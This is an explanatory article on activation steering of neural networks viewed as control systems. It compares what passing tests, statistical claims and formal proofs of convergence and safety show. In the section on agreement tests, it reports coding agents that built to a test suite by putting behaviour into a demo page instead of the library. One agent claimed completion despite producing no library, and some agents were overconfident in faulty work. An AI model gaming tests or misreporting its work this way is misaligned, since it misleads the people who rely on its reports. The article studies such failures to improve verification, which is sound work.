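# What Passing Software Tests Can and Cannot Show About a Controller Acting on a Neural Network's Internal States

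## Controllers that act on a network's internal states, and what a guarantee about them says

Activation steering changes how a trained neural network behaves by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers have used it to make language models produce less toxic text, answer more truthfully and overcome refusals, and have also applied it to networks that generate video or control robots. In the last few years, some have begun to describe this work in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. In an early example, *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues asked whether someone choosing the prompts could drive a language model to any state. Later work moved the intervention from the prompt into the network.

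The vocabulary came with claims common in control engineering, such as that the steered network converges to a target, that it stays inside a safe region, or that no other controller would do the job more efficiently. The controller's code may also pass all its tests. How much those tests support each claim depends on what the claim means, and explaining that requires some definitions.

### From a hidden state to a control problem

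A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the hidden state, or activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it, which *CircuitSteer* (2026) writes as

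hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + Fₖ(hₖ),

where hₖ is the hidden state entering layer k. Fₖ contains attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Because every layer reads from and writes to this running vector, as *VIAS* (2026) explains, an edit to it changes what the model does.

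The simplest edit adds a fixed steering vector, changing hₖ to hₖ + λv, where v is a direction and λ sets the strength. Researchers usually find v by averaging the hidden states over examples that show some property and subtracting the average over examples that lack it. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the vector's effect depends on the hidden state it is added to and on how the remaining layers process the sum.

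Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, turn this into a control problem by writing

hₖ₊₁ = φₖ(hₖ) + uₖ.

The hidden state hₖ is the *state*, and the push uₖ is the *input*. The layer map φₖ, which includes the "hₖ +" of the earlier formula, is the *dynamics*, the rule that takes one state to the next. A *controller* is a rule that computes uₖ, usually from hₖ. The *target*, or setpoint, can be a full vector but is more often a desired reading along one direction.

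For example, let h = (3, 1) be a hidden state with two entries, and let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, point towards toxicity. The reading along v is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. If the target reading is 1, the error is 1 − 2.6 = −1.6. Adding −1.6v = (−0.96, −1.28) to h gives (2.04, −0.28), whose reading is exactly 1. Skifstad and colleagues prove that this is the shortest push that reaches the target reading at a single layer. Only the part of a push along v changes the reading, so a part perpendicular to v would only make the push longer.

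A program that adds the same push λv whatever the network's state runs in *open loop*, like a heater on a timer. If the push depends on the state observed during that run, the network and controller form a *closed loop*, like a heater with a thermostat. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies networks that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It reports that holding selected activations at a constant often disrupted the robot's task, because the constant did not account for changes in the scene. Its closed-loop controller instead computes the push from the gap between a target and the current value. To steer height, for example, it sets the target to twice the initial height.

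Authors disagree about whether some methods are closed-loop. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, describe their design as closed-loop. Skifstad and colleagues object that it computes its signals offline and is in effect open-loop. For the plain additive version, the objection looks right in the respect that matters here, because the errors used to compute the steering vectors are averages over example prompts, so the vector added to a new prompt does not depend on that prompt's hidden state. A theorem about how the average error behaves therefore does not by itself show how the error behaves on an individual prompt.

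### Two clocks: layers and tokens

A "step" in a language model can be one layer or one new token. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) counts layers on a layer clock and tokens on a generation clock. On the layer clock, the input text is fixed, each layer has its own weights, and the run ends after 6 to about 100 steps. On the generation clock, each step includes a full run through the layers, after which the model samples a token and appends it to the context.

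This matters for any claim about the long run. Textbook convergence describes what happens as the number of steps grows without limit, but a 32-layer network stops after 32 layers. Farid instead uses finite-time versions, such as a bound on how far the state can be from the target when it leaves the last layer. Generation can continue for much longer, but its state is a problem because it is the whole context, which grows with every token and never returns to an earlier value.

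In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) identify the exact state as the key-value cache, which stores the vectors that attention looks up for every earlier token at every layer. Because the cache keeps growing, they replace it with a state of fixed size, the hidden state zₜ of the latest token at one chosen layer. They assume that the model always picks the most likely next token and write zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ + uₜ), where t now counts tokens. The function f can only approximate the model, because two conversations can share the same latest vector but have different caches, and they may then continue differently.

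Other groups divide the problem differently. Skifstad and colleagues plan across the layers for a single token and reapply the controller in each forward pass, without planning across tokens. For video generation, where a network refines its output over many timesteps, *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) indexes layers and timesteps as one sequence.

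A result about how a network's state changes from layer to layer does not automatically hold from token to token, or the reverse. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) pushed the hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B towards a target persona at layer 24 or 28, repeating the push at every token. With their stronger controller, the state moved back over the next forward pass by 0.98 to 1.00 times the size of the push, in nearly the opposite direction, at every generation step. The pushes never added up to a lasting shift. With a weaker controller, the same opposition appeared on 84% of steps. All 20 runs placed the controller in the late half of the network, and the paper leaves open whether earlier layers behave the same way. The architecture offers part of an explanation, since a push at layer 28 of 32 can alter the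 cached vectors of only the few layers above it. A push can still affect later tokens through those cached vectors. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes how editing the representation of one token affects later tokens that attend to it.

### Unit tests, integration tests and oracles

A *unit test* checks that one function returns the expected result on chosen inputs. A unit test for the two-entry controller above runs without a language model. It calls the correction function with h = (3, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and target 1, and checks that it returns (2.04, −0.28).

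An *integration test* checks that several parts work together on chosen runs. A programmer might load a small model, attach the controller to layers 10 to 20, generate 50 tokens from each of 20 prompts, and check both the readings at those layers and the finished text. This can catch faults that unit tests would miss, such as a correct function attached to the wrong layer.

Either way, a test needs some way to decide whether a result is correct. Testers call this the *oracle*, a term that William Howden introduced in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a partial function from a sequence of inputs and observed responses to true or false. The function is partial because it may not return a verdict for some behaviour. For the unit test, the oracle is arithmetic with a tolerance for rounding.

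The text from the integration test is harder to judge, because no formula settles whether 50 tokens are toxic. Karnik and Bansal use a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets, and they count a text as a failure when the classifier puts the probability that it is offensive at 0.5 or more. An oracle of this kind can make two kinds of error, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the miss (a wrong result passes) and the false alarm (a right result fails). Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and they warn that test oracles cannot in general be both. Karnik and Bansal also train their controller on labels from the same classifier, so both the controller and the evaluation would miss any kind of harmful text that the classifier overlooks.

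### The claims in logical form

In the table, R is a set of starting states, S is a set of safe states, and J is a cost.

| Claim | Logical form |
|---|---|
| Passed tests | For each of these n inputs, the oracle accepted the result. |
| Convergence | For every start in R, the distance from the state to the target goes to zero. |
| Safety | For every start in R and every step, the state lies in S. |
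| Optimality | For every allowed controller, its cost J is at least as high as the cost of this one. |
| Statistical claim | For inputs drawn from this distribution, the probability of failure is below e, with this confidence. |

The first row concerns a list that someone can read in full, while convergence and safety concern every point of a region. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, works with the *reachable set*, all the states that a closed loop could enter over some period of time. Sampled runs give an estimate that lies inside this set. To rule out a dangerous state, an engineer needs an estimate that contains the whole set, which requires a calculation over all the starting states at once.

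Published safety claims for steered models fit the table fairly directly. In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) guarantee that at each controlled layer, a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) will give the corrected hidden state a score within chosen bounds. They call methods with this kind of guarantee "control" and the rest "steering". However, the set S in their guarantee contains vectors, and they acknowledge that extending the guarantee to the generated text takes "rigid assumptions".

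Convergence is often a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Nguyen and colleagues show that a controller that pushes in proportion to the error keeps the error bounded for suitable gains, but the state settles away from the target if a constant disturbance acts on it. In their simulations, adding a term that accumulates past errors removed this offset but made the state overshoot the target before settling. A state can therefore leave a safe set before it converges.

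A claim that a controller is optimal is meaningless unless it specifies the quantity being minimized and the alternatives being compared. Skifstad and colleagues minimize a sum, over the layers, of penalties on the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the push, with weights that they tune by experiment. "Optimal" therefore means optimal under those weights. Running the chosen controller on more prompts can't rule out an alternative with a lower total, because those tests never run the alternative.

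The statistical claim limits how often a controller fails, rather than promising that it works in every case. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a claim for prompts, called k-ε controllability. It holds when, for pairs of a starting text and a desired output drawn from a dataset, the probability that no prompt of at most k tokens produces the output is at most ε. Anyone who estimates such a probability from a finite sample must also state a confidence level, because a sample can make a bad controller look good by chance.

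### A closed loop that passes 41 tests

A one-dimensional example keeps these claims apart. Let x be the error that a controller should bring to zero, and let g be the closed loop, network and controller together, so that an error x becomes g(x) after one step. On the interval from −2 to 2, define g as follows:

- g(x) = 0.5x everywhere except between 1.03 and 1.07
- g(x) = 1.05 for x from 1.04 to 1.06
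- from 1.03 to 1.04 a straight line rises from 0.515 to 1.05, and from 1.06 to 1.07 a straight line falls from 1.05 to 0.535, so that g has no jumps.

This map is an invention, and nobody has measured it in a language model. Its use is to show what follows from what.

Suppose a programmer tests the loop from 41 starts, spaced 0.1 apart from −2 to 2. Each test runs 20 steps, and the oracle accepts if the final error is smaller than 0.001. All 41 tests pass. The start at 2 goes to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and after 20 steps the error is about 0.000002. The starts nearest the odd stretch are 1.0 and 1.1, and from both the error halves at every step. After one step, every tested run lies between −1 and 1, where the loop always halves the error.

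If the starting state is anywhere from 1.04 to 1.06, the next state is 1.05, and so is every state after it. So the claim that the error converges to zero from every start in [−2, 2] is false, even though all 41 tests passed. The same claim is true for starts in [−1, 1].

Safety is a separate property from convergence. If the safe set is [−2, 2], the loop is safe for every starting value, because g never returns a value below −1 or above 1.05. If the error must instead be at most 1 from the first step onwards, the 41 runs all meet the requirement, but the run that starts at 1.05 does not.

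The statistical claim depends on how the starts are distributed. Trapped starts make up about 0.5% of the interval [−2, 2] (the trap includes a small part of each sloping line). The claim "the failure probability is below 1%" is therefore true for starts drawn uniformly from that interval. With the same loop and code, the failure probability is about 20% if the starts are drawn uniformly between 1.0 and 1.1.

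A controller is optimal here if no allowed controller has a smaller sum of squared errors from the start through step 20. The allowed controllers include one that halves the error everywhere. From a start at 1.05, that controller's sum is about 1.5 and g's is about 23. The two sums are identical from each of the 41 tested starts.

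## The case for tests: what a passing suite establishes

The 41 tests of the example map missed a trap that anyone trying to prove convergence would have found. Programmers who rely on tests reply that a proof is about equations and is useless if the program computes something else.

A thread on the Hugging Face forum, *Dual-Phase Softmax Steering on Llama-2 Residual Stream Yields Identical POPE Results*, shows how easily the two can come apart. A developer wanted to stop LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that answers questions about images, from describing objects that are not there. The planned controller would keep the share of the model's attention that falls on the image, p, above a threshold τ. Using a linear approximation of p, the developer derived the shortest push that brings p up to τ:

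u = (τ − p) ∇p / ‖∇p‖²,

where ∇p is the direction in hidden-state space along which p rises fastest. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in images, the steered model's results were identical to the unsteered model's.

The posted code differs from the formula in at least one way. It caps the factor (τ − p)/‖∇p‖² at 0.5. If p is 0.1 below the threshold and ∇p has length 0.01, the formula gives a factor of 1,000 and a push of length 10, while the capped code gives a push of length 0.005. The cap may not have caused the problem, since a reply in the thread lists several other possible causes, including hard-coded positions for the image. But rereading the derivation would never reveal the cap, while a test comparing the code's push with the formula's would fail as soon as the cap took effect.

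Tests also run on the real network, with whatever version of the surrounding software is installed. Since version 4.54 of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models, the layers of Llama and Qwen models have returned an array of hidden states instead of a tuple containing that array. Dumas (2025) reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that took the tuple's first item to get the hidden states for a whole batch of prompts could now get only those for the first prompt. Dumas's library, nnterp, tests each model as it loads, and those tests caught the change on the first day. A proof about the controller would have remained valid after the update without revealing the problem.

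### What each check on a steering controller establishes

Programmers usually attach a controller through a *hook*, a function that the software calls when a chosen layer runs and that can change the hidden state there. The most basic test checks that the hook acts at the intended layer and token. It can record every hidden state in two runs on the same prompt, one of them with a fixed push after layer 14 at the prompt's last token. The runs should match before the push, and right after it the last token's hidden state should differ by the push. The states of earlier tokens should match at every layer, because in these models a token's hidden state never depends on later tokens.

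The tokens a hook acts on matter as much as the layer. As the POPE developer points out, the model computes its answer to a yes-or-no question while processing the prompt, so a hook that acts only on generated tokens runs too late to change that answer. When nnterp loads a model, its checks include the shapes of the layers' outputs and whether an intervention changes the final output. Dumas calls these sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may go undetected.

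With the gain set to zero, the steered model should reproduce the unsteered output exactly, since adding zero changes nothing. If it doesn't, the hook has a side effect, such as converting the numbers to a lower precision. A hook that never runs also passes this test, so a second test is needed in which the gain is not zero and the output has to change. The reply in the forum thread proposes a good version, which runs the prompt with and without steering and compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no" before the model picks a word. If the scores match to within numerical noise on many prompts, the controller is probably having no effect. If the scores change but the answers stay the same, the controller has an effect, but attention to the image may not be what decides the answer.

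Sign and scale call for a worked example, and the choice of example matters. The unit test in the previous section used h = (3, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and a target reading of 1. If the programmer reversed the sign of the push, the reading would go from 2.6 to 4.2, and the test would fail. But v has length 1. For a vector of any other length, the shortest push is

u = (b − v·h) v / ‖v‖²,

where b is the target, and a program that leaves out the division by ‖v‖² passes the test anyway. With v = (3, 4), the initial reading is 13. The correct program moves h to (1.56, −0.92), where the reading is 1, and the faulty one produces a reading of −287.

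A formula like this one is a *closed form*, which means it gives the answer directly, with no search. A numerical solver can instead search for the shortest push that makes the reading equal b. If the two agree on a few hundred random inputs, the algebra and the code are probably both correct, because the solver doesn't use the algebra. The same method works for controllers that plan over many layers. On a small artificial system with three linear layers, the solver can minimize the total cost over all three pushes at once, and the test compares its answer with the controller's. Agreement shows that the code solves the stated problem, but not that the problem describes the network well.

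Another check compares generation with and without the key-value cache. Without the cache, the model recomputes the vectors of earlier tokens for every new token, which is mathematically equivalent. A hook that pushes only the newest token can break this equivalence, because the cached run keeps the effects of earlier pushes, while the uncached run recomputes the earlier tokens without them. The gap can become large because the effects of repeated pushes can build up across layers and tokens, as *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) explains. The test should use 32-bit arithmetic, since Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) found in *The Illusion of Equivalence* that 16-bit rounding made even unsteered models write different text with and without the cache.

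Finally, a *regression test* checks for a failure that someone has already found. When a prompt triggers a fault in the controller, the programmer fixes the fault and adds the prompt to the suite, so that a later edit cannot bring the fault back unnoticed. For the example map, adding a start at 1.05 to the 41 others would make the suite fail until someone removed the trap.

### Property-based tests and reference implementations

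All the worked examples above need a person to supply the right answer. In *property-based testing* the programmer instead states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a program generates inputs in search of a counterexample. For the correction function, with any hidden state h, any nonzero v and any target b, the rules could be:

- after the correction, the reading equals b
- applying the correction a second time changes nothing
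- doubling both v and b leaves the push unchanged.

The last rule is *metamorphic*: it relates two outputs, and we can check it without knowing the correct value of either. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example sin(π − x) = sin(x). The program that forgets to divide by ‖v‖² breaks the doubling rule, because doubling v makes its push four times as large.

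Testing rules of this kind finds real bugs in mature numerical software. Maaz and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's Claude that reads Python code, proposes properties and tests them. They ran it on 100 packages. One property was that NumPy's sampler for the Wald distribution, which covers only positive numbers, should never return a negative one. It sometimes did, because the code lost precision when it subtracted nearly equal numbers. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

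A property can also be wrong. The agent reported a bug in a date library because its Easter function sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended because of a difference between calendars. Two of the authors reviewed a sample of 50 bug reports and judged 56% valid. Stating a rule therefore moves the oracle problem from individual answers to the rule. The search can also miss failures. In the example map, a hundred starts drawn uniformly from [−2, 2] would all miss the trap about 60% of the time.

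A *reference implementation* is a second program for the same job, usually slower and simpler, whose output serves as the oracle. For a steering controller, it might be a few lines that follow the published equations literally, with no caching or batching. The programmer must decide which outputs to compare and how much difference to allow, and either choice can let a defect through.

### Defects that agreement tests missed

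*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI published in July 2026, collects eight projects that used coding agents on scientific software. Coding agents are programs in which a language model writes, runs and revises code. In one project, Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho had GPT-5.2 rewrite bayesm, a statistics package for the language R, in the faster language Rust. The package fits Bayesian models, for example of how consumers choose between products. Its *samplers* draw thousands of parameter values from the posterior, the distribution that describes what the data imply about the parameters.

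Random draws from two programs never match one for one, so Bai and Ho compared averages. For each population mean in the model, they divided the difference between the two programs' averages by the posterior standard deviation and counted any result above 0.25 as a failure. The basic rewrite, bayesm-rs, passed on every workload they evaluated and ran at least 2.31 times as fast as the original on their main benchmark.

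They then had agents add two samplers, HMC and NUTS. Both need an estimate of how widely each parameter varies so that they can take larger steps along parameters that vary more. The agents' code supplied one divided by the variance instead of the variance itself. Both samplers still passed on a simulated choice model with four coefficients, where the largest gaps were 0.071 and 0.095. The parameters of that model all varied by about the same amount, so every estimate was wrong by the same factor, and the automatic tuning of the step size cancelled the error. A vector of length 1 hides a missing division in much the same way. The fault showed up on a second model, in which one parameter varied about nine times as widely as the others and neither sampler converged.

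A separate defect, in how NUTS built its trajectories, biased a covariance parameter, which describes how consumers' preferences vary together. The agreement test compared only means, so it could not detect this. Bai and Ho found it with *simulation-based calibration*, a procedure that Talts, Betancourt and colleagues described in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). One round goes as follows:

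1. Draw a "true" parameter value from the prior, the distribution that the model assumes before it sees any data.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Run the sampler on the dataset.
4. Record the rank of the true value among the sampler's draws.

Given the simulated data, the true value is a draw from the posterior, so its rank among 99 independent draws from a correct sampler is equally likely to be any of the 100 possible ranks. Over many rounds, the histogram of ranks should therefore be flat. The histogram for the covariance parameter was tilted before the fix and consistent with a flat one afterward. Bai and Ho then ran between 500 and 1,000 rounds per model on the corrected samplers and found no further bias.

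The method needs no reference implementation because the simulation supplies the right answer. Talts and colleagues stress that it checks only the computation, so a perfectly calibrated sampler can still be fitting a model that describes the world incorrectly. A programmer could similarly test a steering controller on an artificial network with linear layers, where they can calculate the correct error after each layer by hand.

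Another extension, a rewrite of a tree-based method called HART, shows how much a test's result depends on the measure of agreement. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with those of the original, but 11 of its 14 coefficients fell outside the tolerance of 0.25. The agents had used one fixed constant where the original adapts to the scale of each coefficient. Correlation is a poor check for such faults because it ignores errors of scale. A controller whose pushes were all twice as large as they should be would still correlate perfectly with the correct one.

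Results can also look right for the wrong reason. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, coding agents tried to rediscover a known method of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 episodes with the main model, and 4 of 8 with two others, the agent reached a plausible result through reasoning that failed when conditions changed.

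The eight projects in the field report are a selected group, described by the people who ran them, so they don't show how common such defects are. They do give reason not to treat one passed suite as conclusive, particularly when the suite compares a few averages on well-behaved data. They aren't simply evidence against testing, since other tests exposed the defects in bayesm-rs.

### A passing suite and a missing library

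Tests can also exercise the wrong code. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running Claude Opus 4.7 and GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.5, to rebuild a table component for web pages as a reusable library in a different framework. A suite of 222 tests operated the table in a browser and checked whether it behaved like the original. The tests ran on a demo page because a browser can show a library only through a page that uses it.

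Each agent made nine attempts. In three, it had no access to the tests. In the other six, it could run them without limit and see each test's name and result, but not the test's code. Ma and colleagues then checked whether four features of the table, such as sorting and selecting rows, came from the library. They called a feature's library code dead if it worked but the demo never used it.

| Condition | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with a dead or absent library feature |
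|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Access, and the agent ran the tests | 11 | 221 or 222 | 7 |
| Access, but the agent never ran them | 1 | 161 | 0 |

In the seven runs, the agents had written the missing behaviour directly into the demo page. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent reported in its final message that the component was finished and 222 tests had passed. The score did not distinguish these seven runs from four others with near-perfect scores, in which the demo did use the library for all four features.

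To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues replaced library functions with versions that do nothing and ran the tests again. In one run where the demo used the library to resize columns, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed. In a run where that part of the library was dead, all 29 still passed. Disabling other dead features also made no difference to the results.

The suite was complete in Barr and colleagues' terms, because a correct library would have passed every test, but it was not sound, because no test checked the requirement that the behaviour come from a reusable library. A steering project has the same weakness if its tests run a demonstration script that adds the push with its own code and never run the packaged controller that the theorem describes.

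Ma and colleagues tested two agents on one task, with three runs per setting, and leave open how common the behaviour is. There are signs of a wider gap between passing tests and being acceptable. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* cites a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that pass the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. An agent's own verdict adds little, because agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors, according to *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its field report.

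### Independent oracles, hidden tests and inserted bugs

Defenders of testing answer these cases with better tests. One remedy is to take the expected results from a source other than the code, because if a program applies a wrong rule consistently, every test derived from that program will pass. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for an agent to write property-based tests for 25 applications built by other agents. One agent wrote down properties from the document describing what the application should do before reading the code, while the other worked from the code alone.

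The agent that started from the description wrote 566 tests and found 126 candidate bugs. The agent that used only the code wrote 1,384 tests and found 113. They shared 70 bugs, and each found dozens that the other missed. The bugs found only from the description tended to be violations of the intended workflow, while those found only from the code were more often failures on malformed or extreme inputs. A language model judged which bugs were real, and the agents' instructions also differed in other ways, so the totals are less informative than the small overlap. For a steering controller, the results suggest deriving some tests from the published equations before reading the program, and others from weak points in the code.

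Independence can also fail when the tests are at fault. In one project in the OpenAI report, a faulty check raised a false alarm, and the agent changed code that had not caused the problem in response. Li and colleagues conclude that the tests need human review too, especially when agents help write them.

Another remedy is to keep some tests away from whoever writes the code. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, hiding the tests' source was not enough, since the agents could still tell what to aim for from the tests' names and results. Telling the agents to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal did not reliably help either: GPT-5.5 left library features dead in two of the three runs that included this instruction. Agents with no access to the tests built real libraries, but these scored lower because they were incomplete. Withholding every test therefore deprives the author of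 useful feedback.

A compromise is to give the code's author one set of tests and judge the code on another. Suyash Shringarpure did this in the OpenAI report when asking an agent to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes. Early on, the agent proposed fixing the size of data structures to suit the small development dataset. The version Shringarpure eventually chose cut running time by 25.1% on held-out synthetic data, but by only 14.7% on real human data. For a steering controller, the held-out set could include new prompts, other target values and a second model.

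The most direct way to find out whether a suite would catch a bug is to add one deliberately. In *mutation testing*, a programmer or a tool inserts small bugs into the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests. Each altered program is called a mutant, and the suite "kills" it if at least one test fails. Ma and colleagues did something similar when they disabled parts of the library. The table applies mutation testing to the steering controller.

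| Inserted bug | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of the push | Zero gain | Worked example with v = (0.6, 0.8) |
| Leave out the division by ‖v‖² | Zero gain, and the example with v = (0.6, 0.8) | Worked example with v = (3, 4) |
| Always return a push of zero | Zero gain, and cached against uncached | Comparison with a numerical solver |
| Attach the hook one layer too late | Zero gain, and all the arithmetic checks | Comparison of recorded hidden states |

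The zero-gain check passes in every row, so a suite that relied on it would be nearly useless against these bugs. Line coverage would not reveal this weakness, because it counts the lines that ran whether or not a test checked their results. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, for example, gives a figure of 66% for the main file of an interpretability library.

Mutation testing also lets researchers compare kinds of test. Shukla and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 40 Python projects by Ravi and Coblenz, in which each property-based test killed about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. They also ran their own two agents on 100 benchmark problems built from established Python libraries, with 365 bugs inserted by the benchmark's creators. One agent found 88% of the bugs and the other found 85%. Together they wrote 5,449 tests, which missed 23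 of the bugs.

Inserted bugs measure how well a suite detects mistakes in the code, but a closed loop can fail even when the code has no mistakes. The trap in the example map could come from the network itself, even if the controller's program follows its equations exactly and its suite detects every inserted bug.

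## The case for proof: a property shown for every state in a region

A regression test for the trap at 1.05 can't rule out another trap between two tested starts. People who accept only proof argue that adding tests will never rule one out.

Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) made the argument with a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and although one multiplication took only tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, which gives 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible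 values, far too many to test exhaustively.

Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the program's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Mathematical induction was the only pattern of reasoning he knew that worked for loops. It shows that a property holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves it. Proofs about closed control loops take the same form. An engineer shows that one step from any state in a region has some property, and induction extends the result to every later step.

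### Lyapunov's theorem and the barrier condition

The standard tool for proving convergence is a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy that runs down as the state approaches the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the theorem for systems that move in steps. Let g be the closed loop, x* the target and S a set of states that contains x*. Suppose that:

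- S is *forward-invariant*, which means that if x is in S, then g(x) is in S too
- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in S
- for some fixed κ > 0, V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S.

Then every run that starts in S converges to the target x*. Each step multiplies V by at most 1 − κ, so after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value, and this bound shrinks to zero. If V is continuous and S is closed and bounded, V can be close to zero only near x*, so the state must approach x*.

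In the example map, let V(x) = x² and let S be the interval from −1 to 1. The loop halves every error in S, so V(g(x)) = 0.25x² and the decrease condition holds with κ = 0.75. This proves that the loop converges from every starting point in S, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

Forward invariance is not enough without the decrease condition. The whole interval [−2, 2] is forward-invariant under g, but a run that starts at 1.05 stays at 1.05.

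The decrease condition also isn't enough without forward invariance. Suppose the region is the square of states (x, y) with both entries from −1 to 1, V = x² + 100y², and the loop moves (0, 1) to (5, 0). V falls from 100 to 25, as the condition requires, but the new state is far outside the square. The condition has been checked only inside the square, so the state could go anywhere next.

Engineers usually get forward invariance from V itself. They choose a box B around the target and a level ρ, and let S contain the states in B where V(x) < ρ. Li, Zhong and colleagues show that, once V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, it is enough to verify one condition for every x in B:

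V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B.

A state in S has V below ρ, so its successor must lie in B and have a smaller V. The successor is therefore also in S. In the square above, choosing ρ = 1 makes S a thin ellipse in which y never exceeds 0.1. The state (0, 1) is outside S, so the theorem does not cover it.

This recipe can certify far fewer states than actually converge. With V(x) = x² and κ = 0.75, the largest region it certifies for the example map is |x| < 1.03, about half of [−2, 2], although about 99.5% of starting states converge. Someone who knows where the trap is can instead let S be all of [−2, 2] except the stretch between 1.03 and 1.07. Every state in this set moves to a value between −1 and 1, so the set is forward-invariant and the theorem covers 99% of the interval. A small certified region may therefore result from a poor choice of V or S rather than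 a poor controller.

To prove safety, engineers use a *barrier function* h, which is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. Li, Zhong and colleagues state the condition for systems that change continuously, where h may fall no faster than a rate of αh. The counterpart for a loop that moves in steps is

h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) for every x with h(x) ≥ 0,

where α is between 0 and 1. If h is at least zero now, it is at least zero after the next step and so, by induction, after every step. For the example map with safe set [−2, 2], take h(x) = 4 − x² and α = 0.5. Because g(x) always lies between −1 and 1.05, h(g(x)) is at least 2.89, while the right-hand side is never above 2. The loop is therefore safe for all time, trap included, since a barrier function doesn't have to bring the state anywhere.

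Mandal, Amir and colleagues, in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, draw a related distinction between safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) and *liveness* properties (something good eventually happens). A finite run can violate a safety property, so a test can detect the failure, but only an infinite run can violate a liveness property. If a test of convergence stops after 20 steps with the error still large, it can't show whether the state is stuck or just converging slowly.

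### How a verifier checks a whole box

For V(x) = x² and a loop that halves the error, the decrease condition can be proved in one line of algebra. When g or V contains a neural network, engineers use a verifier. One of the most widely used is α,β-CROWN, which accepts functions built from simple operations such as addition, multiplication and the usual activation functions. It came first in an annual contest for such tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

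The example map is itself a small network of this kind. With ReLU(z) equal to z when z is positive and to 0 otherwise,

g(x) = 0.5x + 53 ReLU(x − 1.03) − 53.5 ReLU(x − 1.04) − 51.5 ReLU(x − 1.06) + 52 ReLU(x − 1.07).

To check that V(x) = x² falls at every step, the verifier must show that F(x) = x² − g(x)² is positive over the box [−2, 2], leaving out a small neighbourhood of zero. It proceeds roughly as follows:

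1. Search for a counterexample by starting from many points and moving each one in the direction that lowers F.
2. If the search fails, enclose each operation between two straight lines that are valid over the box.
3. Working backwards from the output, substitute these lines into one another until they give a single bound, F(x) ≥ ax + b.
4. Compute the smallest value of ax + b over the box. If it is positive, the whole box is verified.
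5. Otherwise split the box in two and repeat from step 2 on each half, looking for counterexamples along the way.

For a ReLU whose input z ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line in step 2 is 0.75(z + 1), which is exact at both ends and 0.75 too high at z = 0. The lower line can be any αz with α between 0 and 1. (This α is unrelated to the one in the barrier condition.) If z cannot change sign in the box, the ReLU is linear there and needs no approximation. In step 3, the lower bound on F uses the lower line for each operation with a positive coefficient and the upper line for each operation with a negative one.

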